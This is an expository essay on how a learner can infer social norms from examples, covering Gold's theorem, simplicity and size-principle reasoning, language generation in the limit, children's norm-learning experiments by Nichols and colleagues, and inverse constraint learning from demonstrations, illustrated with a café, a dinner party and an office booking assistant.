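Brandom argues that the regulars' reactions can't settle which norm they follow, because reactions are also behaviour, and a finite series of glares fits as many patterns as a finite series of seatings. The regulars might be glaring at people who sit at table 10, at strangers, or at anyone with a wet coat. A regular might also glare by mistake, having taken the stranger for someone else. Since people can sanction correctly or incorrectly, a learner who wants to infer a norm from sanctions already needs to know something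 about the norms for sanctioning.

Brandom describes a community in which people must show a leaf from a certain tree before they enter a hut. The others might beat an offender with sticks, which any observer would notice. Or they might treat him as no longer entitled to attend a festival. An observer could then recognise the sanction only by understanding another norm, which determines who is entitled to attend.

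Brandom asks what makes it the case that a community has a particular norm, whereas Gold asked whether a learner can find out which norm it has. The objection matters to both questions. Negative examples solve the problem in Gold's model because each is correctly labelled, but nobody in the café provides such labels. Even so, the candidate rules need not be equally credible. The rule about hats is implausible, and a learner needs a principled way to rank such a rule below the ordinary one.

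### How much Gold's theorem shows

Many cognitive scientists took Gold's theorem as support for the idea that children are born with knowledge of grammar. They argued that children learn to speak with little or no correction, which the theorem rules out unless something limits the languages they consider.

Johnson thinks the argument uses "learnable" in two different senses. A family of languages is *identifiable* if it meets Gold's definition. It is *acquirable* if almost any normal child in almost any normal setting will learn the language, or something close enough to it, between the ages of one and five. Neither implies the other. Gold's definition requires exact success on every possible sequence of sentences, but it allows any kind of learner and sets no time limit. Children have a few years and, on one estimate Johnson cites, about 4.3 million sentences.

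Requiring the learner to be right after n examples is enough to make nearly every family unidentifiable. If two candidates overlap, the opponent can fill the first n places with acts that both permit, wait for the learner's guess, and then continue with examples from the candidate the learner did not guess. The café's rule would also be unidentifiable under this requirement, since every visit to tables 1 to 8 fits both "all twelve" and "only the first eight".

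Johnson compares Gold's theorem with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Calculator makers have never had to worry about this, because the troublesome cases are far from anything their customers type in. The troublesome cases for Gold's theorem are similarly remote from ordinary life, such as guests conspiring for years to mislead one newcomer about how late he may arrive. Gold's theorem therefore leaves open whether newcomers in ordinary company can learn norms well enough from compliance.

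The theorem does rule out one easy way around the problem, which is to treat absence as a kind of negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that learners could do this. A learner might, for instance, drop a wide guess for a narrower one after a thousand examples that include nothing only the wide guess would allow. Johnson replies that the theorem covers every possible learner, including this one. An opponent could hold the revealing example back until the 1,001st turn. To use absence as evidence, the learner has to be able to assume that nobody is choosing the examples to deceive it.

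### Simplicity

Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, make an assumption of this sort and reach a much more hopeful result. They suppose the sentences come from a computational process with a random element, like a program that tosses coins as it runs. Their ideal learner follows a simplicity principle, which favours the hypotheses that give the shortest description of everything seen so far. A description is a computer program that reproduces the data, and each extra bit of length halves the program's weight in the learner's predictions.

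The café example illustrates why this penalises guesses that are too wide. A watcher who thinks customers might sit at any of twelve tables needs log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, to record each choice. If he thinks they choose among only eight, he needs 3 bits per choice, plus a single note that tables 9 to 12 are excluded, which might take ten bits. The narrower account saves about 0.58 bits per visit, so it is shorter overall from the eighteenth visit on.

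Chater and Vitányi's Overgeneralization Theorem limits how much the ideal learner can overgeneralize. At each step, the learner gives some probability to continuations that the true grammar forbids. The expected total of these probabilities over an infinite sequence is at most K/ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that generates the sentences. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected total is at most about 1,443, which averages less than 0.15 per cent per observation over a million observations. But nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify the conduct of an office, and if it took ten million, the limit would be over fourteen million, which guarantees nothing about the first million observations.

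A learner in this model can draw conclusions from what it never hears. In Chater and Vitányi's example, a child has heard "went" a great many times and never "goed". If "goed" were a word, it would very likely have come up, so the child can reasonably conclude that it is not. A learner in Gold's model could not conclude this, because it would have to allow for a sequence in which "goed" is legitimate but first appears after a billion uses of "went".

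Computers can only approximate the ideal learner's calculations. Chater and Vitányi also assume unlimited data, and their results about grammaticality require error-free data. They present the work as evidence that positive examples contain enough information, but leave open whether a child or any real machine could extract it.

A further problem in applying the theorem to norms is that it concerns predictions, so a wrong belief about something that never happens doesn't count against the learner. This is sensible for language, where any two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences that neither will ever say. But the ideal learner will be equally accurate in predicting that tables 9 to 12 stay empty whether they are forbidden or draughty. It can predict what people do without knowing what they would object to. That is enough for somebody who only wants to do what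 the regulars do, but it is no guide to acts that no regular would ever perform.

Simplicity offers a partial answer to Brandom. "Tables 1 to 8 until the end of 2030, and any table afterwards" takes longer to write than "tables 1 to 8", so the learner ranks it lower. But a critic could invent a language in which the gerrymandered rule is the shorter of the two. Both rules fit everything that could happen before 2031, so no observation until then would correct the ranking. The preference for the ordinary rule is reasonable, but the learner can't get it from the record.

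### The size principle

A simpler calculation from Bayesian statistics captures much of the same idea. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, who used it to explain how people generalise from a handful of examples, calls it the *size principle*. Let h be a hypothesis about which acts a norm permits, and |h| the number of acts permitted under h. Assume each example is an independent random draw from the permitted acts, all equally likely. If h is true, the probability of any particular series of n examples that fit it is (1/|h|)ⁿ. A hypothesis that excludes any of the examples gets a probability of zero. Of those that remain, the narrowest makes the examples most probable, and its advantage grows exponentially with n.

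Suppose a café has twelve tables, and a watcher initially thinks it equally likely that all of them are open to everyone and that tables 9 to 12 are forbidden. He then sees ten visits, all to tables 1 to 8. If nothing is forbidden and all the tables are equally attractive, the probability that all ten visits would be to those eight tables is (8/12)¹⁰, or 0.017. If tables 9 to 12 are forbidden, the probability is 1. The watcher should now put the probability of a prohibition at 1/(1 + 0.017), or 0.98.

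Learning this much from ten visits depends on the assumption that the tables are equally attractive. Suppose instead that each of the four unused tables is only a twentieth as attractive as each of the other eight. A visitor who is free to sit anywhere will then choose one of those eight with probability 8/8.2, and ten visitors in a row will do so with probability 0.78. The same ten visits now raise the probability of a prohibition only from 0.50 to 0.56.

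The watcher would also learn something if a stranger sat down at table 10 and a regular glared at him. Suppose regulars glared at 54 per cent of people who took a forbidden table, which was the rate of objections to a lone intruder in Milgram's queues, and at 3 per cent of people who took a permitted one. A glare would then be 18 times as likely if the table was forbidden, so it would multiply the odds of a prohibition by 18. A compliant visit multiplies those odds by 1 + a/2, where a is the attractiveness of each of the four tables relative to the rest.

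| Attractiveness of tables 9 to 12, relative to the others | Chance that ten visits avoid them if nothing is forbidden | Probability of a prohibition after ten visits | Compliant visits worth as much as one glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as attractive | 0.001 | 0.999 | about 4 |
| Equally attractive | 0.017 | 0.98 | about 7 |
| A twentieth as attractive | 0.78 | 0.56 | about 117 |
| Nobody would ever choose them | 1 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

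The value of a compliant record depends heavily on how much people would want to do what they are not doing. A few observations of people passing up something obviously desirable are strong evidence that it is prohibited, and some algorithms infer prohibitions from the rewards that people forgo. But even a long record provides no evidence of a prohibition on something people would never think of doing.

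A watcher seldom knows how attractive the tables are, and this uncertainty can limit what he learns. Suppose he starts with even odds on a prohibition, but thinks that if there is none, there is a one in five chance that nobody would ever think of sitting in that corner. Each compliant visit is evidence against the idea that people like the corner and are free to use it, but not against the idea that they have never thought of it. With more visits, the probability of a prohibition rises towards 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, but never exceeds it. One glare would then raise it to about 0.99.

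The inference also assumes that the ten visits are independent. If one man makes all ten and always sits at the same table, they provide little more evidence than a single visit. A single visit raises the probability of a prohibition only to 0.60, even when the tables are equally attractive.

The size principle can also make a learner far too cautious. If customers choose at random among eight tables, ten visits will on average use only about six of them. The hypothesis that only those six are allowed makes the ten visits (8/6)¹⁰, or about 18, times as probable as the hypothesis "tables 1 to 8" does. A sensible watcher would still favour "tables 1 to 8", because there are 924 ways to choose six tables out of twelve and he had no prior reason to single out these six. If he began with equal confidence in "some set of six tables" and "tables 1 to 8", and divided the former evenly among the 924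 sets, "tables 1 to 8" would still be about fifty times as probable as the six he saw in use. Without such initial beliefs, he would treat every accident of where people sat as a rule. Brandom's objection applies here too, since the watcher cannot get those beliefs from the ten visits.

### Acting acceptably without knowing the limit

All of these learners try to find the boundary, but a guest at the dinner party can comply without knowing where it is. If she always arrives within a minute of the stated time, she will be within the norm whichever candidate is true.

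In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, motivated by language models, proved a much more general result of this kind. Their learner sees the same stream of examples as Gold's, but at each step it has to produce a new member of the set they come from, rather than name the set. It achieves *generation in the limit* if, after some finite time, everything it produces belongs to the set. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, contrast this result with Angluin's. Identification is impossible for most interesting families, but generation is possible for every countable family of infinite sets, meaning every family whose sets one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

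The algorithm works through the numbered list, looking for candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. It produces an unseen item from the last such candidate it has reached. The examples eventually rule out every candidate listed before the true set that does not fully contain it. From then on, the true set passes the test, and any later candidate that passes must lie inside the true set. The algorithm may go on guessing too narrowly forever, but it no longer produces anything forbidden.

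The learner loses breadth in exchange, since it may draw its output from an ever smaller part of what is permitted. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can eventually produce *all* the remaining permitted items only if the family is identifiable. The condition is slightly weaker if the learner may miss a finite number of items, but even the regular languages, which are much simpler than human languages, fail to meet it. Partial coverage is easier to achieve. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that covers at least half of the true set in the long run, for every countable family. Coverage here is the share of the first n permitted items, in a fixed order, as n grows. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the examples may use up the other half and the learner may not repeat them.

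### Judging what somebody proposes

Checking someone else's plan is harder than choosing a safe act of one's own. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a detector that is given examples of correct statements and must decide whether a language model ever produces incorrect ones. For any statement, the detector can check whether the model would produce it. They prove that a successful detector exists for a family exactly when the family is identifiable, so Gold's and Angluin's restrictions apply again in full.

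At the dinner party, let the plan be "I'll turn up whenever it suits me". The opponent shows the detector only early arrivals until it rejects the plan, as it eventually must if there is a limit. Then the opponent shows later and later arrivals until the detector approves the plan, as it must if there is none. After that the opponent brings in nobody later until the detector rejects the plan again. This can go on for ever, and the detector never settles. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a different family, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, but this seems to be a slip. The smallest number in the sequence gives the answer away, so that family is identifiable. The theorem itself doesn't depend on the example.)

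Karbasi and colleagues state that their results still hold if the examples arrive at random instead of from an opponent. Random visits were so informative in the café because the watcher assumed he knew how attractive each table was. Random sampling helps much less when the learner has no idea how often people would choose each permitted act.

Detection becomes possible for every countable family once the detector also receives labelled negative examples. The detector can simply approve the plan until it sees one of the plan's acts labelled "forbidden", and reject the plan from then on. If the plan contains a forbidden act, its label will eventually arrive, because the model assumes that somebody labels every possible act. For norms, that much labelling would be very hard for anyone to provide.

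Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem and Karbasi and colleagues' theorem are about sets of strings, so they apply to norms only by analogy. The analogy suggests that an agent may need to know less to act acceptably than to judge any act that somebody proposes. An office assistant that can choose when and where to hold a meeting can keep to rooms and hours much like those already in the log. But people usually ask for something specific. If the user wants the fourth-floor room on Friday at two, the assistant has to judge that proposal, and two years of compliant bookings may not show whether it is acceptable.

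The analogy also depends on how well its idealisations hold. A real record will contain breaches that nobody remarked on, included as if they were positive examples. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Raman and Raman, 2025) shows that generation remains possible for every countable family if the record contains a finite number of wrong examples, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are or where. But the paper also constructs an infinite family in which a fixed number of examples is always enough without errors, and a single wrong example destroys that guarantee. The first result also assumes a finite number of errors, which is a vanishing proportion of an endless record, whereas people in an office keep committing and overlooking small breaches at a fairly steady rate.

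The requirement that the family be countable is stronger than it sounds. It holds if each candidate norm can be given a finite description, however long. But if Garfinkel is right that no list of rules covers every case, a norm might correspond to an arbitrary set of acts, and there are uncountably many such sets. Panigrahi and colleagues describe an uncountable family for which an opponent can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct item. People's norms may still form a countable family. If a program could in principle simulate how the regulars would react to each new act, that program is a finite description of what they accept, even though none of them could state it.

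Finally, a learner can succeed in the limit after any finite number of errors, and it gets no signal when it has made the last one. These errors hardly matter if they are ungrammatical sentences, but they can matter more if they breach workplace norms. An agent would meet the definition even if it booked sales meetings into the prayer room every Friday for three years, provided it never did so again.

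## How do people learn norms from so few violations?

Children learn many of the norms around them within a few years, without seeing every permitted act. Shaun Nichols, a philosopher at Cornell University, argues that they do this by ordinary statistical reasoning. Adults point out a few acts as wrong, and the child works out from these how far the rule extends. The child is much better off than the watcher outside the café because she has negative examples from the start, and adults have labeled them as such.

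### Doing and allowing

Suppose a boy at nursery pours paint on the floor and the teacher says, "That's against the rules." The rule may be *act-based*, which means it prohibits producing an outcome but not allowing it. Or it may be *consequence-based*, which means it prohibits both, so a girl who sees a pot of paint tipping over and doesn't catch it has also broken the rule. The teacher's remark fits both readings, but people tend to choose the act-based one.

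Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, use the size principle to explain the preference for act-based rules. A consequence-based rule forbids everything the act-based rule forbids, and also forbids allowing the bad outcome to happen. If the consequence-based rule were the true one, some of the violations that adults point out should be cases of allowing the outcome. When they are all cases of causing it, the act-based rule is the better explanation.

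The examples in Nichols's account are violations, so the narrowest hypothesis is the one that forbids least, whereas in the café, where the examples were permitted acts, it was the one that permitted least. Preferring the narrowest hypothesis therefore makes a learner lenient when people point out breaches to her and strict when she sees only compliance.

*Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, describes experiments in which participants saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every sample violation was an act that caused a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to similar acts, but they did not think that a person broke it by failing to prevent the outcome. To teach them that the rule covered omissions, the experimenters had to include omissions among the samples.

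*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 work judged a rule to be act-based after a single example of somebody intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle can't easily explain such a quick conclusion by itself. If half of all violations of a consequence-based rule would be doings and half allowings, one doing is twice as probable under the act-based rule. That example would move a learner from even odds to only 67 per cent confidence that the rule is act-based, and she would need four such examples to reach 94 per cent. If she already believed that nine rules in ten are act-based, however, a single example would take her to 95 per cent.

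Ayars and Nichols suggest that people do hold a belief of this kind, which they call an *overhypothesis*, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like. They tested whether experience could change it. In their first study, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new one also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. In the third, participants read examples of laws before learning a new rule. Those whose examples included strict-liability laws, which people can break by accident, were more likely to think that the new rule covered accidents too.

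These results show that a few examples can shift people's expectations about rules. They are weaker evidence about where those expectations came from, since people could revise an inborn expectation in the same way. Ayars and Nichols claim only that people *might* have acquired the preference for act-based rules from the many such rules they had met before.

### Acts that no rule mentions

The rules people teach leave most possible acts unmentioned. A *closure principle* is a default for these acts. It can be natural liberty, which permits whatever the rules do not forbid, or residual prohibition, which forbids whatever they do not permit. The legal scholar John Mikhail regards a closure principle as part of an inborn moral grammar. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, argue instead that people can infer which principle applies from how the rules are taught.

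They invented the "rules of mice" to test this, and Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a third version in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*. Adults read about a farm with a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn. The mice have a rule book with only two rules, which an older mouse teaches them. Some participants read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn, others read that mice must not, and those given the new version read that mice *must*. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how far it was permissible, forbidden or obligatory for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. Forty adults read each version.

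| The two rules in the book | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The participants had read nothing about the green barn, yet those who read permissions thought it was off limits and those who read prohibitions thought it was open. Nichols and Gaus explain this by *pedagogical sampling*, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative things to tell the learner. A helpful teacher listing the permitted barns would have included the green one if mice could visit it, and one listing the forbidden barns would have included it if they could not.

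The results for obligations were less clear. Permissibility ratings averaged 4.02, which was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, though participants generally denied that the green barn was forbidden. Stegall and colleagues conclude that adults infer natural liberty once the mice have met their obligations. But the ratings were very spread out, with a standard deviation of 2.27 when the largest possible on this scale is about 2.5. Most people must have answered near one end or the other, so they disagreed about whether "you must go there" implies "and nowhere else".

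Children aged four to six tended to answer this question the other way. Of the 33 who heard that mice *have to* go into the red and yellow barns, 23 said it was not okay for Marky to enter the green one. In the other two versions, the children's answers roughly followed the adult pattern, but less strongly. Of the 34 who heard permissions, 23 said the green barn was not okay, a result that just missed statistical significance. Of the 35 who heard prohibitions, 25 said it was okay, and older children were more likely than younger ones to say so.

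These results are provisional because the researchers had tested only 103 of a planned 120 children. Some children may also have found the questions hard, since thirteen of those who heard only prohibitions said that Marky *had to* enter the green barn.

Nichols and Gaus found that adults who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to infer natural liberty, so people start out favoring that principle over the other. They were less inclined to infer natural liberty if the unmentioned act could do harm.

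The way someone teaches a rule lets a learner infer things about acts that the rule doesn't mention. If a waiter tells a newcomer "You can sit at tables 1 to 8", this suggests that table 10 is off limits. If the waiter instead says "Not 9 or 10, please", this suggests that table 11 is allowed. The newcomer can rely on these inferences because the waiter knows the rules and is trying to help.

The regulars did not choose their tables to inform anybody, so the watcher across the street can't treat the empty tables as examples that a helpful teacher left out on purpose. If he reads the regulars' habits as a list of permissions, he will conclude that everything else is forbidden (residual prohibition) without the assumption that justified this conclusion in the experiment. The participants also knew that the book contained exactly two rules. Nobody can tell a newcomer how many tacit norms there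 are, and a list of an office's written prohibitions will leave out most of what the staff would object to.

### Whom does the rule bind?

A learner also has to work out who must follow a rule. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till, and a customer who learned the norm by watching a cashier would wrongly think that customers may take money too. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people infer who a rule applies to from the pattern of violations.

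Researchers showed 480 adults an island with about a hundred inhabitants of two invented kinds, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each kind wore a ribbon. In a video, participants saw four ribbon wearers, all of one kind, and were told of each, "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other characters, including a ribbon wearer of the other kind and a visitor called a Zorg, were breaking the rule. The researchers varied what share of the population was of the same kind as the violators.

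If that group is 20 per cent of the island and the rule binds everyone, the chance that four randomly chosen violators all belong to it is about 1 in 600. If the group is 80 per cent of the island, the chance is about 41 per cent. A learner who starts with even odds should therefore be nearly certain that the rule binds only that group if it is the minority, and much less certain if it is the majority.

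| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Unbiased learner's probability that the rule binds everyone | Adults who applied it to the other group | Adults who applied it to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 72% |

The adults' answers moved in the direction the size principle predicts, but the adults were much more inclined to think the rule applied to everyone than the calculation predicts. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may assume norms apply broadly unless they learn otherwise. The calculation also treats the four violations as a random sample. In the 20 per cent condition, 28 members of the majority wore ribbons and nobody commented on them. A participant who suspected that the speaker had looked at only part of the island would reasonably treat that silence as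 weaker evidence that the rule didn't apply to the majority. So would a participant who knew, from Emerson's work, how often people let breaches pass.

The 120 children in a second study saw only the 20 and 80 per cent versions. Among usable answers, seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone 24 per cent of the time when the violators came from the small group and 55 per cent when they came from the large one. Five- and six-year-olds did so about 60 per cent of the time in both cases. But when children stated the rule in their own words, even the younger ones took some account of the group's size.

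All of these learners received labelled violations. Partington and colleagues describe their evidence as entirely positive, meaning that nobody told the participants who was exempt from the rule. In this report's terms, however, each ribbon wearer in the video was a negative example, correctly labelled and with no doubt about which act the label referred to. Someone learning from a glare in the café can't be sure that it marks a real violation or which act prompted it.

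### Norms from conduct alone

Children often infer a norm without seeing anyone violate it. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Marco Schmidt and colleagues found that three-year-olds inferred a norm when nobody had expressed one. According to Stegall and colleagues' summary, the inferred norm affected both how the children behaved and what they enforced on others. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity" in their title. A three-year-old in the café might see one customer hang up his coat before sitting down and then tell off the next customer for keeping his on.

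Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho reported a related result for groups in 2017. In Partington and colleagues' example of this research, children hear that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, but nobody mentions a rule or objects to anything. Most children between three and twelve still say it is not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the younger ones are especially likely to say so.

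An adult has told the child what Hibbles do, so this is not quite learning from silent observation. People also use sentences like "Hibbles eat red berries" to teach norms, as in "We don't eat with our fingers." A child who takes the sentence as an instruction may be making a sensible guess about why the adult is telling her. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir concluded in a 2021 meta-analysis of studies covering 1,369 children that children's inferences about new norms respond appropriately to the evidence. Earlier researchers had compared the children's answers with random guessing, so they had counted some conclusions as bias even though the evidence favoured them.

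Adults, too, can infer norms from behavior if they consider what else would explain it. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) gives the example of someone picking up litter from the pavement. Few people enjoy this, so observers conclude that the person probably feels obliged to do it. A three-year-old who sees one arbitrary action and infers a norm has no such grounds for the inference.

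Children also copy steps that have no effect on the result, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. An adult might tap a box twice before opening the lid, and the child will tap it too. Stefanie Keupp and her colleagues found in 2013 that preschoolers may treat the useless step as part of how one ought to do the activity. They objected when a puppet left it out, and objected more when the adult had presented the sequence as a named activity than as a way of getting a result. In later experiments by the same group, children copied useless steps less often when the setting changed or when the step had a material cost. The copying therefore depends partly on what children think the adult is doing.

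*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes a simulated learner that only watched others and made a similar mistake. It found more of the real norms the longer it watched, but in most cases many of the norms it inferred did not exist. One cause was "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions", the paper's term for apparent rules against things that nobody happens to do. The café's corner tables could be an example.

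A child who starts out too strict can at least correct the error by watching what people do, but she can't learn where the boundary is from strictness alone. She begins by treating habits and norms alike, and learns to tell them apart as people laugh at her mistakes, explain things and answer questions.

### Are the examples too few?

Mikhail thinks that such evidence cannot account for what people end up knowing. His argument, which philosophers call the *poverty of the stimulus*, follows Noam Chomsky's about grammar. People draw fine distinctions, for instance about when there is a duty to rescue someone or which risks are unreasonable, and hardly anybody teaches these distinctions to children. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of family conversations, which found that parents rarely give young children explicit moral instruction, and that when they do it is mostly "no!" or "don't!".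 Mikhail argues that if the distinctions are not in the evidence, the child must supply them.

Nichols replies that a learner can get more information from a handful of "don'ts" by noticing what is missing. If adults almost never rebuke children for *allowing* something, that is evidence that the rules are about doing. He treats the distinction between intended and foreseen harm in the same way. A child who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the harm, while a child who sets off the fire alarm, knowing that a classmate will cry, only foresees it. On this account, people foresee everything they bring about intentionally, so a rule against intentional harm is narrower than a rule against foreseen harm. If all the examples are of intentional harm, the size principle favours the narrower rule, and the child needs no inborn principle to learn it.

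The mice experiments give this reply some support, because participants changed their closure principle according to the rules they had read, which a fixed, inborn default would not predict. But the participants were adults who already had long experience with rules. Their leaning towards liberty after mixed training could reflect an inborn default that evidence can override, or a lifetime of learning rules that were mostly prohibitions.

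Nichols's learner also faces Brandom's difficulty about how to rank the candidate rules. The four violations in the island experiment fitted a rule about those four individuals alone, and the size principle would favour that rule unless the learner already found it implausible. A nativist could accept that children learn individual rules statistically and still hold that the initial ranking is inborn. Overhypotheses could supply a ranking, but a learner already needs some ranking to form her first overhypothesis.

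In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the philosopher Joshua May (2023) is sympathetic to Nichols but thinks his account relies too heavily on parents telling children the rules. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions. Children may learn that white lies are an exception by noticing that nobody is punished for them and that being told one doesn't hurt much. May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can say that people learn these wider rules from examples of omissions, but somebody has to provide the examples, and omissions are easier to overlook than harmful actions.

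Some changes in what people accept also can't be explained by the number of violations they have seen. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a relative or friend came out, when they could no longer reconcile their love for that person with their general disapproval. May regards this as reasoning about consistency. According to the blog post on the 2016 experiments, people also ask what a rule is for, and extend or restrict it accordingly. If the café keeps tables 9 to 12 for a chess club that meets in the evenings, a newcomer who knows this can work out that nobody will mind if he eats breakfast at table 10. He could not have learned that from being rebuked one evening, or from seeing the table empty on a hundred mornings.

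## How do algorithms infer limits that nobody is seen to cross?

A learner who knows what people want can infer limits from the options they pass up. Suppose a courier carrying parcels from his van to an office door always walks round the lawn, which takes 12 steps, although going straight across would take 8. Anyone who knows that he wants to reach the door quickly can guess from the four extra steps that the grass is off limits, without a negative example such as seeing someone shouted at for stepping on it. Computer scientists use this reasoning in *inverse constraint learning*, a family of methods for inferring which acts are off limits from how a skilled actor pursues a known goal.

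Suppose these are his only two routes, and he usually but not always prefers the shorter one, choosing each route he is free to take with probability proportional to e^(−steps). If he may cross the lawn, he will go round it with probability e^(−12)/(e^(−12) + e^(−8)), or about 1.8 per cent. If he may not, he will always go round. One walk round the lawn is therefore about 56 times as probable if crossing is forbidden as if it is allowed. The figure is much lower if crossing saves him nothing, or if the ground is so boggy that crossing takes as much effort as 16 steps.

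| Cost of crossing, in steps | Chance that he goes round anyway, if crossing is permitted | Odds in favour of a prohibition from one walk | Walks needed to be 99% sure, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.8% | 56 to 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 50% | 2 to 1 | 7 |
| 16 | 98.2% | 1.02 to 1 | 254 |

A limit that nobody was tempted to cross leaves almost no trace in people's behaviour. The same was true of the café's unattractive tables, but the watcher there had to guess how attractive each table was. We can use the courier's goal to calculate how tempting it was to cross a limit.

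An office assistant could use this to choose which parts of its booking log to examine. On most Fridays other rooms were free at two o'clock, so the empty room on the fourth floor is only weak evidence that people avoid it. But if every other room was full on six of those Fridays, and people met in the canteen or postponed their meetings, those six days are stronger evidence than the rest of the two years.

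### Ruling out the shortcuts

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay developed a version of this for robots. Their program is given what the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as distance, and how the robot can move. For each demonstration, it generates routes to the same goal that do better on that measure and break no known constraint. It repeatedly alters a route in a random direction by a random amount, keeping the result if it still does better than the demonstration. If the demonstrator took the best permitted route, each of these better routes must break an unknown constraint.

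The program then divides the space into cells and tries to mark each one safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated route has to be safe, and every more efficient route has to include at least one unsafe cell. The second condition is weak, since any cell on a ten-cell shortcut could be the reason it is forbidden. The program therefore also changes small pieces of a demonstration, ideally a single point, so that only one new cell could be unsafe.

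In a five-by-five grid there are about 33.5 million possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, because the visited cells had to be safe. Inferring that each shorter route not taken contained an unsafe cell left three candidates. The program could not narrow them further because two cells remained in doubt, and every informative shortcut through one also went through the other.

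Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be learned this way. If the actor moves at most a distance d in one step, an observer can be certain only that an outer shell of the forbidden region, at most d thick, is forbidden. Nobody on foot can reach the middle of a wide lawn without stepping on its edge, so a rule against stepping on the edge alone would explain every detour. This uncertainty makes no difference to a courier on foot, but a delivery drone could land in the middle, and the couriers' detours would not show whether anyone would mind.

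### Finding the likeliest prohibition

Several sets of forbidden cells may fit the demonstrations, and Chou's method does not say which is most probable. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them with the formula used for the courier. A route ξ that earns reward R(ξ) has probability

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

if the set of constraints C permits it, and zero otherwise. In the courier's case, R is minus the number of steps. The number β measures how closely the actor sticks to the best route: at zero he chooses at random, and as β grows he approaches perfection. (The courier's β was 1.) Z(C) adds up e^(βR) over all the routes that C permits, so that the probabilities sum to one.

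The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so the learner can make the demonstrations more probable only by shrinking the normalizing constant Z(C), which it does by forbidding routes the actor would otherwise have been likely to take. The best constraint removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. This is close to the size principle, except that the learner weights each excluded act by how likely the actor would otherwise have been to choose it, instead of counting all excluded acts equally.

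It also leads to the same excessive caution, because if any set of acts could be forbidden, the best explanation of the record is always that everything absent from it is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this with a greedy search that considers only simple constraints, each forbidding a single place, action or feature of the environment. The learner starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that removes the most remaining probability, until another would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations. Two constraints chosen this way remove at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair, and for longer lists the guarantee never falls below 63 per cent.

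They tested it on a simulated nine-by-nine grid, where the actors travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. With 100 demonstrations, the constraints the learner found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because actors heading for the bottom right had no reason to move that way anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the learner matched the observed behaviour very well, but it did so by inferring constraints that did not exist.

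Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They had first estimated people's goal from walks across the same space when it was empty. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, though it also marked three clear places as blocked. Recording people before and after a change is a good way to learn their goal, but few norms have a known start date and a record of what people did before it.

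### Learning from several errands

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a learner tends to forbid whatever the expert did not do. If two constraints differ only about places the expert never visits, the demonstrations fit both equally well. Many training methods also keep some randomness in the learner's behaviour, so it occasionally visits each place it can reach. A search for the constraint that best separates the learner from the expert will then favour forbidding every place the expert didn't go.

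Their remedy is to use demonstrations of many tasks that share the same constraint. Different tasks show more of what is permitted, and they also create new temptations to break the constraint. A courier who delivers only to the office may never use the path past the fountain. If another courier takes it to reach the library, the learner can stop treating that path as forbidden. If the lawn is on the second courier's shortest route too, and he also goes round it, the learner has stronger evidence that the lawn is forbidden.

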